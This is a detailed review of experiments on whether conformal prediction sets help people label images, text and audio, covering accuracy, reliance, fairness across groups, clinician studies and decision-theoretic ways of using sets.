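On GoEmotions and Few-NERD, people who had the model's help would have been more accurate on average if they had always accepted its top label. That label was right for 67.2% of GoEmotions' Reddit comments, eight points more than people achieved with RAPS sets. On ObjectNet, people were more accurate than the classifier even without help, although they saw each photograph for less than a quarter of a second.

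The ObjectNet results also varied by label, so an average gain can include losses on some kinds of image. The classifier was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and on these people with RAPS sets tended to do worse than people without help. On some other objects, such as backpacks and candles, the classifier was better than unaided people, and people with RAPS sets sometimes beat both.

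The adoption rate is how often a person's answer is one of the labels shown. With RAPS sets, this rate was close to the coverage stated on the screen.

| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption with Top-3 | Adoption with RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| GoEmotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Few-NERD | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues describe reliance on the Top-3 lists as higher than expected. Part of the explanation may be that these lists contained the true label more often than stated. On GoEmotions, they contained it for 94.4% of the test comments, which matches the adoption rate of 94%. The longer lists were also more likely to include an answer that people would have given anyway.

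An adoption rate equal to the coverage does not show that people rejected the sets that lacked the correct label. With 92% coverage, someone could choose from the set for 92% of comments and go outside it for the other 8%, even if the sets for those 8% all contained the correct label.

### More trust, the same accuracy

An earlier, much smaller experiment includes the missing Top-1 comparison. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) showed 18 CIFAR-100 images to two groups of 15 people. One group saw the classifier's top label with each image, and the other saw a RAPS set with a 90% coverage target.

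At the end, participants rated their trust in the model from 1 to 10. The average was 8.0 with RAPS sets and 5.9 with single labels (p < 0.001), although the same classifier produced both. Participants also rated the sets as more useful, at 6.9 against 5.4. Average accuracy was 76% in both groups.

Babbar and colleagues chose the images by hand. They included six for which the top label was wrong but the RAPS set contained the true label, two at each of three levels of difficulty. This kept the error rate of the single labels close to the classifier's usual 35%, but it also meant that whenever the single label was wrong, the set contained the true label. So some of the extra trust was deserved, at least for these images. As Cresswell and colleagues object, images chosen this way are not exchangeable with the calibration images, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to them.

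The selection favoured the sets, but accuracy still did not improve. With only 15 people per group, each average had a margin of about five points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size and cannot establish that sets and single labels are equally good. It does show that ratings of trust and usefulness can rise without a similar improvement in accuracy, so they are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy directly. On the easiest third of the images, people with RAPS sets rated their confidence at 8.8, against 7.9 for people with single labels, but were no more accurate.

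Zhang and colleagues also found no advantage over Top-1 or Top-10 displays on easy ImageNet photographs.

In a second experiment, Babbar and colleagues compared ordinary RAPS sets with a scheme that withholds the prediction for some images, which allows shorter sets for the rest. They recruited 60 people in two groups and chose 15 new images. For 12 of the images, both schemes produced sets containing the true label, and the new scheme's set was shorter. Accuracy on these images was 88% with the shorter sets and 81% with the longer ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

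For the other three images, the ordinary RAPS sets contained only wrong labels. The set for a forest image, for example, consisted of "willow tree" and four animals. Participants who saw the ordinary sets chose one of these wrong labels 93% of the time. Participants in the other group read a message that the classifier was unsure and had to decide for themselves. The reported averages imply that they were right about a quarter of the time, so these images were hard even without misleading suggestions. Three images are too few for a reliable estimate, but people clearly did not recognise these sets as wrong.

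### Unequal benefits

The ObjectNet results showed that sets can help with some labels and hurt with others. If the images are of people, sets could also help some age or gender groups and hurt others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this with 600 new participants and three more tasks in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024).

In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. The photographs came from FACET, a dataset that groups the people shown by apparent age. In the second task, participants read short biographies from the BiosBias dataset and chose one of ten occupations. In the third, they listened to actors from the RAVDESS dataset and chose one of eight emotions. The groups in the last two tasks were women and men. In all three tasks, the groups refer to the people in the data,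 not the participants.

Each task had four groups of 50 participants. The first group worked without help. The second saw conformal sets with a single threshold for everyone, and the third saw conformal sets calibrated separately for each age group or gender. The fourth saw average-k sets, which include every label whose softmax score is above a single cut-off, chosen to give a certain average set size. All the sets aimed for 90% coverage.

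Cresswell and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing the odds of a right answer with and without the sets. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so an accuracy of 60% means odds of 1.5. A display that multiplies these odds by 1.37 raises accuracy to about 67%, and one that multiplies them by 0.91 lowers it to about 58%. The statistical model allowed for the difficulty of each example and for each participant giving many answers.

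The benefit ratio in the table is the largest group multiplier divided by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means the sets helped equally with every group. One gap column compares the groups with the highest and lowest coverage, and the other compares the groups with the largest and smallest average sets.

| Task | Type of set | Coverage gap (points) | Set-size gap (labels) | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
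| FACET | One threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| FACET | Separate calibration | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| FACET | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| BiosBias | One threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| BiosBias | Separate calibration | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| BiosBias | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| RAVDESS | One threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| RAVDESS | Separate calibration | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| RAVDESS | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

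Calibrating separately for each group brought the groups' coverage closer together on every task, as expected, but made the benefits less equal. On FACET, prediction sets calibrated this way multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for photographs of older people, compared with 1.34 and 1.08 when all groups shared one threshold. The apparent harm for older people was not statistically significant, partly because the dataset has few photographs of them.

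Cresswell and colleagues had predicted this result. Calibrating each group separately makes the sets longer for groups that are hard for the classifier and shorter for easy groups. People choose better from short sets, so separate calibration helps them most with the photographs that were already easiest.

Across the experiments, the groups that gained more in accuracy tended to have shorter sets and more one-label sets, while differences in coverage were not clearly related to the gains. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for equal set sizes, but no condition was designed to equalise them, so the evidence for this is correlational. The average-k results fit the correlation poorly. On BiosBias, average-k sets had almost the same average length for women and men, yet produced the highest benefit ratio on that task. On FACET, average-k sets had a larger size gap than sets made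 with one threshold, but the benefits were more equal.

Making set sizes equal by shortening the sets for a hard group would also mean leaving out the true label more often, if the classifier stays the same, and people in that group might reasonably object. The benefit ratio compares improvements rather than final accuracy, so a display could help equally with every group and still leave a large accuracy gap between groups unchanged.

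In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human participants to test more ways of building the sets. On the three tasks above, separate calibration again led to less equal benefits between groups than one threshold did, but the sizes of the effects were quite different from those in people. On RAVDESS with separate calibration, one group benefited 79% more than the other when language models did the labelling, compared with 28% when people did. Liu and colleagues propose the simulation as a cheap first step before experiments with people, not as a replacement for them.

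They tested five methods on these three tasks and a fourth, predicting people's income bracket. On each task, benefits tended to be more equal with methods that had smaller set-size gaps, and less equal with methods that had smaller coverage gaps. These trends come from only five methods per task. One promising method groups labels of similar difficulty and calibrates each group separately, without using anyone's age, gender or race. It often gave fairly equal benefits while improving accuracy. They did not test it on human participants.

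### Clinicians

The participants in the experiments above were members of the public, although arguments for prediction sets often use doctors as an example. In *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, Vazquez and Facelli (2022) found 14 papers that applied the method to clinical problems, most of which had no input from practising clinicians. More recently, Hagos and colleagues compared prediction sets with experts' labels for cervical cells, but did not test whether seeing the sets would change the experts' decisions.

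In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). One group received a single suggested diagnosis, and the other received a set of possible diagnoses. The group given sets made significantly more accurate diagnoses, with an effect size (d) of 0.53 on complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Adding a written explanation of the advice improved accuracy further (d = 0.62).

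The study by Folgado and colleagues usefully complements the experiments with the public because it includes a comparison with a single suggestion, and its effects are as large as those of RAPS over Top-3 lists. But it used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which researchers control what appears to be the output of a working system, so it is better evidence for offering cardiologists several diagnoses than for the coverage guarantee behind a real conformal system. The University of California, San Francisco, has also registered a randomised study of whether information about a model's uncertainty improves clinicians' diagnoses and trust, though the registration summary does not mention prediction sets.

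## Do prediction sets help people label out-of-distribution images?

Prediction sets helped people label heavily distorted photographs in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. People were right 63% of the time with RAPS sets, 59% with either Top-1 or Top-10 displays, and 38% with no predictions. They did better with RAPS than with the other displays on photographs that were hard for the classifier, but worse on easy ones. The hard photographs in the test suited RAPS unusually well, so its lead over Top-10 would probably be smaller on typical hard photographs.

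### The task

The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All were adults under 66 who lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and reported no visual impairment or colour blindness. Each of the four display groups had 150 people, and the researchers later excluded one person from the group without predictions.

Each participant labelled 16 photographs in random order, four undistorted and twelve with blur, snow or frost. They could search all 1,000 labels and choose one that was not in the display. They earned $4 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct label. The screen showed their earnings as they went, so attentive participants could probably tell which answers were right. The task took about 20 minutes on average, and slightly longer with Top-10 lists and RAPS sets.

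The Top-1 and Top-10 displays included softmax scores. The RAPS display was a grid of labels sorted by the classifier's confidence, but without scores. In all three, hovering over a label showed an example photograph.

### Sorting the photographs

Zhang and colleagues compared the displays on photographs of different difficulty and with sets of different lengths. They counted a photograph as easy if the classifier gave its true label a softmax score above about 0.49, the median for undistorted photographs, excluding those with one-label sets. They used the same cut-off for distorted photographs. It measures difficulty for the classifier, which may differ from difficulty for people.

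They then split the easy and hard photographs by the size of their RAPS sets, using each group's own median, so a set of 30 labels could count as large for an easy photograph and small for a hard one. From each group they took candidates with set sizes near the median, added some with one-label sets in proportion, and picked the final 80 photographs by hand, ten in each of eight groups. Each participant saw one photograph from each undistorted group and three from each distorted one.

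| Photographs | Top label correct | Top-10 coverage | RAPS coverage | Average RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, easy, smaller sets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Undistorted, easy, larger sets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5 |
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 40% | 100% | 90% | 8.0 |
| Undistorted, hard, larger sets | 50% | 90% | 90% | 51.1 |
| Distorted, easy, smaller sets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
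| Distorted, easy, larger sets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.1 |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 0% | 60% | 90% | 30.1 |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 10% | 20% | 90% | 90.8 |

### Undistorted photographs

People with no predictions labelled 53% of the undistorted photographs correctly. Accuracy was 74% with Top-1, 76% with Top-10 and 73% with RAPS. The classifier's top label was right for 73% of these photographs, so people with predictions did little better than if they had copied it.

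On hard photographs with smaller sets, people were most accurate with RAPS, at 74.2% (95% interval 66.5% to 81.3%), followed by Top-10 at 64.5% (56.4% to 71.7%) and Top-1 at 55.6% (47.2% to 63.7%). Under the Bayesian model used to analyze the answers, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy. The RAPS and Top-10 intervals overlap, so the evidence that RAPS is better than Top-10 here is only suggestive.

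On hard photographs with larger sets, accuracy with RAPS was only 52.8% (43.5% to 60.9%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that reading long sets takes too much effort. Accuracy was probably also low because these photographs were harder to label. People who saw no predictions gave answers that averaged 3.8 steps from the true label in the WordNet hierarchy, compared with 2.4 steps for hard photographs with smaller sets.

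On easy photographs, people did better with the Top-k displays than with RAPS sets. The reported averages imply that people with RAPS sets labelled a little over 80% of the easy undistorted photographs correctly. They could have labelled all of them correctly by always choosing the first label in the set.

### Distorted photographs

The table gives accuracy on the distorted photographs, with 95% intervals in brackets. The paper combines the two groups of easy photographs because their results were similar. The accuracy value for easy photographs with no predictions is an estimate from the other averages.

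| Display | Easy | Hard, smaller sets | Hard, larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | about 38% | 23.6% (19.3–27.6) | 52.2% (47.0–57.7) |
| Top-1 | 89.6% (85.5–93.4) | 16.9% (13.5–20.7) | 40.9% (36.1–46.0) |
| Top-10 | 85.7% (81.0–89.6) | 36.3% (31.4–41.3) | 30.1% (25.3–34.4) |
| RAPS | 79.5% (75.1–83.6) | 45.1% (41.0–51.6) | 51.1% (45.9–56.5) |

On easy photographs, every display more than doubled people's accuracy, but RAPS sets helped least. The classifier's top label was correct for all 20 of these photographs and was listed first in the RAPS sets, yet people shown these sets chose a different label about a fifth of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the softmax scores helped people with Top-10 lists decide which labels to consider first.

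RAPS helped most clearly on hard photographs with smaller sets, which still averaged 30 labels. It raised accuracy by about 21 points over no prediction and by 9 points over Top-10. The intervals for RAPS and Top-10 barely touch, and the difference is roughly estimated at more than twice its standard error. Top-1 showed a wrong label for all ten photographs, and people in that group were correct less often than people who saw no prediction, which suggests that the wrong label misled some of them.

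On hard photographs with larger sets (91 labels), people were also more accurate with RAPS than with either Top-k display, but for a different reason. RAPS did not improve accuracy on average compared with showing no predictions, while Top-1 lowered it by 11 points and Top-10 by 22.

People with no predictions were right more often on these photographs (52%) than on the ones that were easy for the classifier (about 38%). Zhang and colleagues could not explain why people did so well on them. The group had only ten photographs, and several may happen to have shown objects that people recognise easily even through blur or frost.

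In the abstract on their project page, Zhang and colleagues write that prediction sets "excel at assisting humans" with out-of-distribution images. In the published paper's abstract, they claim only "some advantage" in the setting they studied, and this weaker claim fits the results better.

### People, classifier and both together

All three displays produced better results on distorted photographs than either people or the classifier achieved alone.

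| Photographs | People alone | Top label alone | People with Top-1 | People with Top-10 | People with RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 53% | 73% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Distorted | 38% | 52% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

RAPS's four-point lead on distorted photographs depends on how many of them were easy. Compared with Top-1, RAPS was 10 points worse on easy photographs and on average 19 points better on hard ones. Half of the distorted photographs were easy. If more than about two thirds had been easy, Top-1 would have done better overall.

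By the paper's counts, only about 30% of all photographs with these five distortions were easy, so the test's even split between easy and hard photographs put RAPS at a disadvantage. But these distortions were at maximum severity. With milder ones, more photographs would be easy for the classifier, which would favour Top-1.

### How far off the wrong answers were

On hard distorted photographs with smaller sets, people's answers averaged 4.2 steps from the true label in the WordNet hierarchy with RAPS, compared with 4.8 with Top-10, 5.7 with no prediction and 6.2 with Top-1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RAPS sets can lead people towards the right part of the hierarchy even when they choose the wrong label.

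The averages do not show that wrong answers were closer to the truth with RAPS on hard distorted photographs, because they count correct answers as zero steps. A group with more correct answers has a lower average even if its wrong answers are equally far off. Dividing each average by the group's share of wrong answers gives a rough distance for the wrong answers alone. This distance is 7.7 steps with RAPS (4.2/0.549) and between 7.4 and 7.5 with the other displays and with no prediction, so wrong answers were no closer to the truth with RAPS.

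The paper also reports that, for hard distorted photographs, answers were closer to the true label when the RAPS sets were larger (3.4 steps away, compared with 4.2 when they were smaller). The photographs with larger sets were probably just easier for people, and the sets are unlikely to be the cause. The difference was even bigger for people who saw no predictions. Their answers were 5.7 steps away on the photographs with smaller sets and between 3.0 and 3.7 on those with larger sets.

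On hard undistorted photographs with smaller prediction sets, Top-1 predictions may have brought people's wrong answers closer to the true label. People who saw Top-1 predictions were about as accurate as people who saw no predictions, but their answers averaged 1.8 steps from the true label instead of 2.4.

### Correct labels that people overlooked

The sets contained the true label for 90% of the hard distorted photographs. People shown the smaller sets labelled 45.1% of the photographs correctly, so they were right on at most half of those whose sets contained the true label (45.1/90). For people shown the larger sets, the maximum is 57%. The real shares may be lower, because people could also search outside the set and find the true label when the set lacked it.

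Zhang and colleagues report that when people mislabelled undistorted photographs, the correct label was on the screen for 60% of wrong answers with RAPS and 80% with Top-10. Their other figures imply higher shares. People with RAPS mislabelled 27% of these photographs, and the sets lacked the true label for only 5%, so the correct label must have been on the screen for at least 22 of every 27 wrong answers, or about 80%. The same calculation gives at least about 90% for Top-10. The paper's lower figures may come from a different way of counting.

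When people using RAPS mislabelled distorted photographs, the correct label was among those shown at least 86% of the time. Their main difficulty was recognising it, so higher coverage would have prevented few of their errors. By contrast, on hard photographs with larger sets, top-10 lists contained the correct label only 20% of the time. People using them were right 30% of the time, so at least a third of their correct answers came from outside the list.

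### How much people relied on the displays

The researchers counted the participants who took all of their answers from the display.

| Display | All answers from the display, undistorted | All answers from the display, distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 39% | 3% |
| Top-10 | 95% | 25% |
| RAPS | 90% | 48% |

These figures exaggerate the drop in reliance, because people labelled twelve distorted photographs and only four undistorted ones, so they had more chances to choose a label outside the set for the distorted ones. If people had relied on RAPS equally for both kinds, and each choice was independent, about 73% (0.9 cubed) would have taken all twelve answers from the sets. The actual share was 48%, so reliance did fall. For Top-10, the expected share was 86% and the actual share was 25%, a much larger fall. This makes sense, since Top-10 lists more often lacked the right label.

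Most participants also described how they had approached the task. About 81% of those with predictions mentioned consulting them, and very few ignored them altogether. In the RAPS group, 39% looked at the predictions first and then checked them against their own judgement, compared with 17% of the Top-1 group. In both groups, 23% formed their own idea before looking. A quarter of the Top-10 group used the list only when they could not recognise the object, compared with 10% of the RAPS group.

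The displays also affected how people searched. In the Top-1 group, 60% said they used the label hierarchy to find a better match, compared with 23% of the Top-10 group and 28% of the RAPS group. Some participants looked for signs of the classifier's confidence. Of the 35 people with Top-10 lists who expressed trust in the predictions, about half gave more weight to labels with high scores. Of the 26 people with RAPS sets who expressed trust, half concentrated on the first labels, so they would use a long set much like a short Top-k list.

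### What people would pay for the predictions

At the end, participants stated how much they would pay, from nothing to $8, to have the same display for another 16 photographs. The averages were $1.84 for Top-10, $1.78 for RAPS and $1.70 for Top-1. The predictions had increased people's bonuses by only about 90 cents to a dollar, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that people may overvalue all three displays. RAPS had the largest benefit, but people did not offer clearly more for it.

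The averages may exaggerate this. The median offer was $1.00 for both RAPS and Top-1, and $1.50 for Top-10. The typical person with RAPS therefore offered about what the sets were worth, and a few high offers raised the average. The question was also hypothetical, and people tend to be more careful when they spend real money.

### Were the hard photographs typical?

RAPS coverage was about 95% on the 40 distorted photographs in the experiment but about 80% on all photographs with the same distortions, while Top-10 coverage was 70% on both. The choice of photographs thus gave RAPS a larger advantage over Top-10 than it would have on a random sample.

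The difference is larger for hard photographs alone, and we can roughly estimate coverage on them from the paper's counts. The classifier nearly always ranks the true label first for easy photographs, so almost all the misses are on hard ones. With glass blur, for example, RAPS missed the true label for 7,000 photographs, and about 20,300 were hard, so coverage on the hard ones was about 65%. The table averages these estimates over the five distortions.

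| Display | Coverage on all hard distorted photographs (estimate) | Coverage on the 20 in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | about 19% | 5% |
| Top-10 | about 59% | 40% |
| RAPS | about 72% | 90% |

RAPS coverage was 50 points higher than Top-10 coverage on the hard photographs that people saw, but only about 13 points higher on hard photographs in general. When picking photographs by hand, the researchers started with those that had the lowest scores for the true label, which may explain why the Top-k displays did so badly. It is less clear why RAPS coverage was so high, and with only 20 photographs it could be chance.

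The selection probably had a large effect on the results. With smaller sets, RAPS coverage was 30 points higher than Top-10 coverage, and people were 9 points more accurate with RAPS. With larger sets, the gaps were 70 and 21 points. In both cases, each extra point of coverage went with about 0.3 points of accuracy. If that ratio held for a coverage gap of 13 points, RAPS would lead Top-10 by only about 4 points of accuracy on typical hard photographs. Two groups of ten photographs are weak evidence for this ratio, but a smaller lead seems likely.

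Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, writes that they would ideally have tested sets whose stated coverage was false. She is right that it would have taken a lot of cherry-picking to make RAPS coverage fall as much as Top-1 accuracy did, but a smaller failure would have been easy to arrange. The sets for a random sample of photographs with glass blur would have missed the true label 28% of the time, far more than the 5% the designer had accepted.

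The participants may not have known about the 95% target. The paper's description of their instructions covers the screen layout, the bonus, the predictions and the search tools, but mentions no coverage figure. The experiment therefore tested how people use the sets, not whether they trust a guarantee that no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether large sets would still help if their coverage fell.

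### Other limits of the design

Top-1 and Top-10 showed softmax scores but RAPS did not, so the displays differed in more than the number of labels. The missing scores may have put RAPS at a disadvantage on easy photographs but helped it on hard ones, because a high score for a wrong label could mislead people. Testing a Top-10 list without scores, or a RAPS set with them, would have separated the effect of the scores from the effect of the number of labels. Zhang and colleagues also suggest comparing RAPS with Top-k lists whose scores have been recalibrated.

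The experiment also did not include a long list of fixed length. On hard distorted photographs, RAPS sets had three to nine times as many labels as the Top-10 lists. People might have done as well with a fixed list of 60 labels as with the RAPS sets, although it would have been tedious to use on easy photographs.

Participants using each display gave about 450 answers for each group of distorted photographs, but each group contained only ten photographs. The statistical model allows for differences between participants but has no term for individual photographs, so its intervals leave out most of the uncertainty about how the displays would perform on other photographs. If everyone with RAPS recognised the object in one photograph and nobody with Top-10 did, that photograph alone would give RAPS a 10-point lead in its group, more than the 9 points observed with smaller sets.

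The distortions also made the task harder for people. Without predictions, people correctly labelled 53% of undistorted photographs and 38% of distorted ones. Different objects in the two groups of photographs may explain part of this difference. Other shifts may make the classifier less accurate without affecting people. For example, someone can easily recognise a sketch of a squirrel even if the classifier was trained only on photographs, and would then have little need for a set. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing this case separately.

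### Why the results on ordinary images differ

Zhang and colleagues found no overall advantage for RAPS on undistorted photographs, while *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* found an advantage on all three of its tasks. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflicting results.

| | *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* | Zhang and colleagues, undistorted photographs |
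|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 10 or 20 | 1,000 |
| Average RAPS set size | 1.7 to 2.5 | 20.3 |
| Fixed lists for comparison | Top-3 | Top-1 and Top-10 |
| Softmax scores | hidden in both displays | shown with Top-1 and Top-10 only |
| Selection of examples | drawn from the test data | half easy, half hard |
| Examples per person | 50 or 100 | 4 |

Set size is probably the most important difference between the two experiments. A two-label set narrows the choice more than a Top-3 list does, but sets can also grow to twenty labels, which is longer than a Top-10 list. The experiments agree where their conditions are most alike. RAPS also had the highest accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on hard undistorted photographs with smaller sets (8 labels on average).

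Half of the photographs in the experiment were hard, which made the sets longer on average. Among all undistorted photographs, about three quarters were easy and more than half had one-label sets. The experiment therefore included fewer one-label sets than people would see in practice, and RAPS had its largest advantage with one-label sets in the other experiment.

The softmax scores also made the Top-10 lists a stronger baseline than the unsorted Top-3 lists, because people could see when one label had a score of 90% and the rest almost nothing. Each person in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also saw only four undistorted photographs, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

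### Later work

In their later experiment on age and gender groups, Cresswell and colleagues showed people the expected coverage alongside each set. When all groups shared one threshold, coverage on FACET differed by 11.4 points between age groups, so any single coverage figure was off by 5.7 points or more for at least one group. Calibrating each age group separately made the figure more accurate, but it also changed the sets, so we can't tell from the results how people respond to a wrong figure.

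Ding and colleagues simulated users, including an expert who picks the true label whenever the set contains it and a guesser who picks a label from the set at random. They did not study distorted images, but on the hard distorted photographs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, their expert would be right 90% of the time. The guesser would be right about 3% of the time with sets of 30 labels and 1% with sets of 91. Real people were right 45% and 51% of the time, respectively, so they could recognise a good deal in the photographs but often chose the wrong label.

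Hullman and colleagues say that organisations often keep people involved in decisions because people may adapt when the data change. They recommend studying how well people notice changes that a model may not detect. Blur, snow and frost at maximum severity are obvious, so Zhang and colleagues' participants had a clear warning that the classifier might be less accurate. People would have no such warning if, for example, a plant app started receiving photographs from a region with different species.

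## How should a person use a prediction set, and do people come close?

Someone with calibrated probabilities can multiply the loss from each possible mistake by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the lowest total. A prediction set doesn't give probabilities for its labels, so this calculation requires additional information or assumptions. Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single way of using a set is best for a person who wants the lowest average loss. They describe several strategies, which differ mainly in what the person knows or assumes besides the set.

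### What a set is worth

A decision problem consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, what the person sees before acting, and a loss for each combination of action and state. In the image-labelling experiments, the state is the true label, the action is the label the person submits, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In medicine, some mistakes are much more harmful than others, and the actions may include ordering another test.

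A good decision can still turn out badly. If the features in a patient's photograph most often indicate melanoma, a doctor who acts on that is right to do so, even if this patient turns out to have psoriasis. Hullman and colleagues therefore judge a strategy by its average loss, not by single outcomes. They define the value of information as

Δ = R_∅ − R,

where R_∅ is the lowest average loss for someone who knows only how common each label is. R is the lowest average loss for someone who also sees the set and knows how sets relate to true labels.

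Their example has three labels, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The table adds invented counts for 600 past inputs and a classifier that produces only three different sets.

| Set shown | Inputs | A is true | B is true | C is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 260 | 249 | 7 | 4 |
| {A, B} | 200 | 37 | 158 | 5 |
| {B, C} | 140 | 14 | 35 | 91 |

The sets contain the true label for 570 of the 600 inputs, so their coverage is 95%. Without the sets, the best strategy is to always answer A, which is right for half of the inputs. With the sets, the best answers are A for {A}, B for {A, B} and C for {B, C}. These are right for 498 inputs (83%), so the average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.17, and the value of the sets is 0.33.

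### Two ideal users

The person who gives those three answers is one of two ideal users that Hullman and colleagues describe. This person knows how often each label is true when a given set appears, but learns nothing from the image. After seeing {B, C}, they use the last row of the table, which gives probabilities of 10% for A, 25% for B and 65% for C. They have no direct use for the coverage guarantee, and this particular set contains the true label only 90% of the time.

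Nobody could learn such a table for ImageNet, because a thousand labels can form 2^1000 different sets, and most of the long ones would never appear twice.

The other ideal user knows exactly how the features of an image relate to its label. This person does at least as well as the first but gains nothing from the set, because the classifier computed it from the same image. Prediction sets can therefore help only people whose knowledge is incomplete. Hullman and colleagues also argue that if people knew nothing about how images relate to labels, it would make little sense to leave the final decision to them.

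### Simpler strategies

Real users are somewhere between these extremes. One strategy is to form an opinion first and then use the set to check it. Hullman and colleagues model this by giving the labels in the set a combined probability of 1 − α and the labels outside it a combined probability of α. Within each group, the person divides the probability in proportion to their prior beliefs p:

- for a label in the set, (1 − α) × p(label) / (sum of p over the set);
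- for a label outside it, α × p(label) / (sum of p over the labels outside).

With the set {B, C} and 95% coverage, A gets a probability of 0.05. B has twice the prior probability of C, so B gets 0.95 × 2/3 = 0.63 and C gets 0.95 × 1/3 = 0.32.

Another strategy is to use only the set. The person treats its labels as equally likely and the others as impossible, which gives probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The table compares the strategies, and its last column shows how often each would be right over all 600 inputs.

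| Strategy | A | B | C | Answer for {B, C} | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | A | 50% |
| Checking one's own guess | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | B | 54% |
| Even choice within the set | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | B or C | 68% |
| Ideal use of the sets | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | C | 83% |

Checking does badly here because it treats the average coverage as the probability that this particular set contains the true label, and because it ignores what the set implies about B and C. When this classifier gives B a high probability, it usually returns {A, B}, so seeing {B, C} is evidence for C. Checking would be correct if the possible sets never overlapped and each contained the true label 95% of the time, but real conformal sets overlap a lot.

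The ranking in the table depends on the invented counts. Hullman and colleagues note that the simpler strategies may do better or worse than ignoring the set, depending on the setting. Checking also makes more sense for someone who has already looked at the image, because their prior beliefs then include what they saw.

In a variation of checking, the person also spreads belief to labels similar to those in the set. Someone who sees three breeds of terrier in a set may also consider a fourth that is missing from it. Hullman and colleagues model this by adding every label within a certain distance of one in the set, for example in the WordNet hierarchy. This helps if the classifier tends to find the right branch of the hierarchy but miss the exact label, but it also makes the set less informative. If A is similar to B in the example above, the widened set contains all three labels and no longer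 rules any out.

People might also use sets to save attention. Economists' models of rational inattention subtract a penalty for mental effort from the payoff of a decision. Few people would seriously compare a blurred photograph with 1,000 labels for a reward of 25 cents, so it can be rational to consider a handful and accept more mistakes. A set narrows the choice with little effort from the person, who can then concentrate on telling its labels apart. By this account, a set with 91 labels should help much less than one with two, because it still leaves too many to consider.

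### Guarding against the worst case

The remaining strategy needs no probabilities. For each action, the person finds the largest loss that any label in the set could cause, and then chooses the action for which this loss is smallest. The rule is useful only when some wrong labels cause larger losses than others. If they all cause the same loss, every answer to a set of two or more labels has the same worst case, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

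Suppose A, B and C are diseases, the set is again {B, C}, and a doctor has four options. The first three columns of numbers are invented losses, and the last three summarise them.

| Action | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C | Worst loss in the set | Worst average loss at 95% coverage | Average loss with ideal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for B | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
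| Treat for C | 20 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12.4 | **5.0** |
| Treat for both | 200 | 8 | 8 | **8** | 17.6 | 27.2 |
| Refer to a specialist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10.0** | 10.0 |

Under the worst-case rule, the doctor treats for both diseases, because the loss is then at most 8 if the patient has B or C. A doctor who knew the ideal probabilities of 10%, 25% and 65% would treat only for C.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that the worst-case rule is optimal for a certain kind of risk-averse person. This person wants to set a limit on the loss for each patient, with the limits as low as possible on average. The loss may exceed its limit for a share α of patients. In finance, such a limit is called the value at risk.

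If the doctor knows only the sets and their coverage, they cannot rule out that the true disease is always the one in the set that would cause the greatest loss under the chosen action. The doctor therefore cannot safely promise a loss below an action's worst loss in the set, and should choose the action whose worst loss is smallest. Diseases outside the set do not affect the choice, because the goal already allows 5% of the promises to fail. The proof requires an error rate below 50%.

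Kiyani and colleagues also show that a risk-averse person can do as well with sets as with full probabilities, provided the sets are designed for that person's losses. RAPS and similar methods ignore those losses. The best sets for such a person may not come from a threshold on a nonconformity score, and lowering the error rate may remove some labels as well as add others. Kiyani and colleagues' method builds sets from the model's probabilities and the person's losses, and keeps the coverage guarantee for exchangeable data. In their tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave better outcomes than sets from older methods at the same level of risk.

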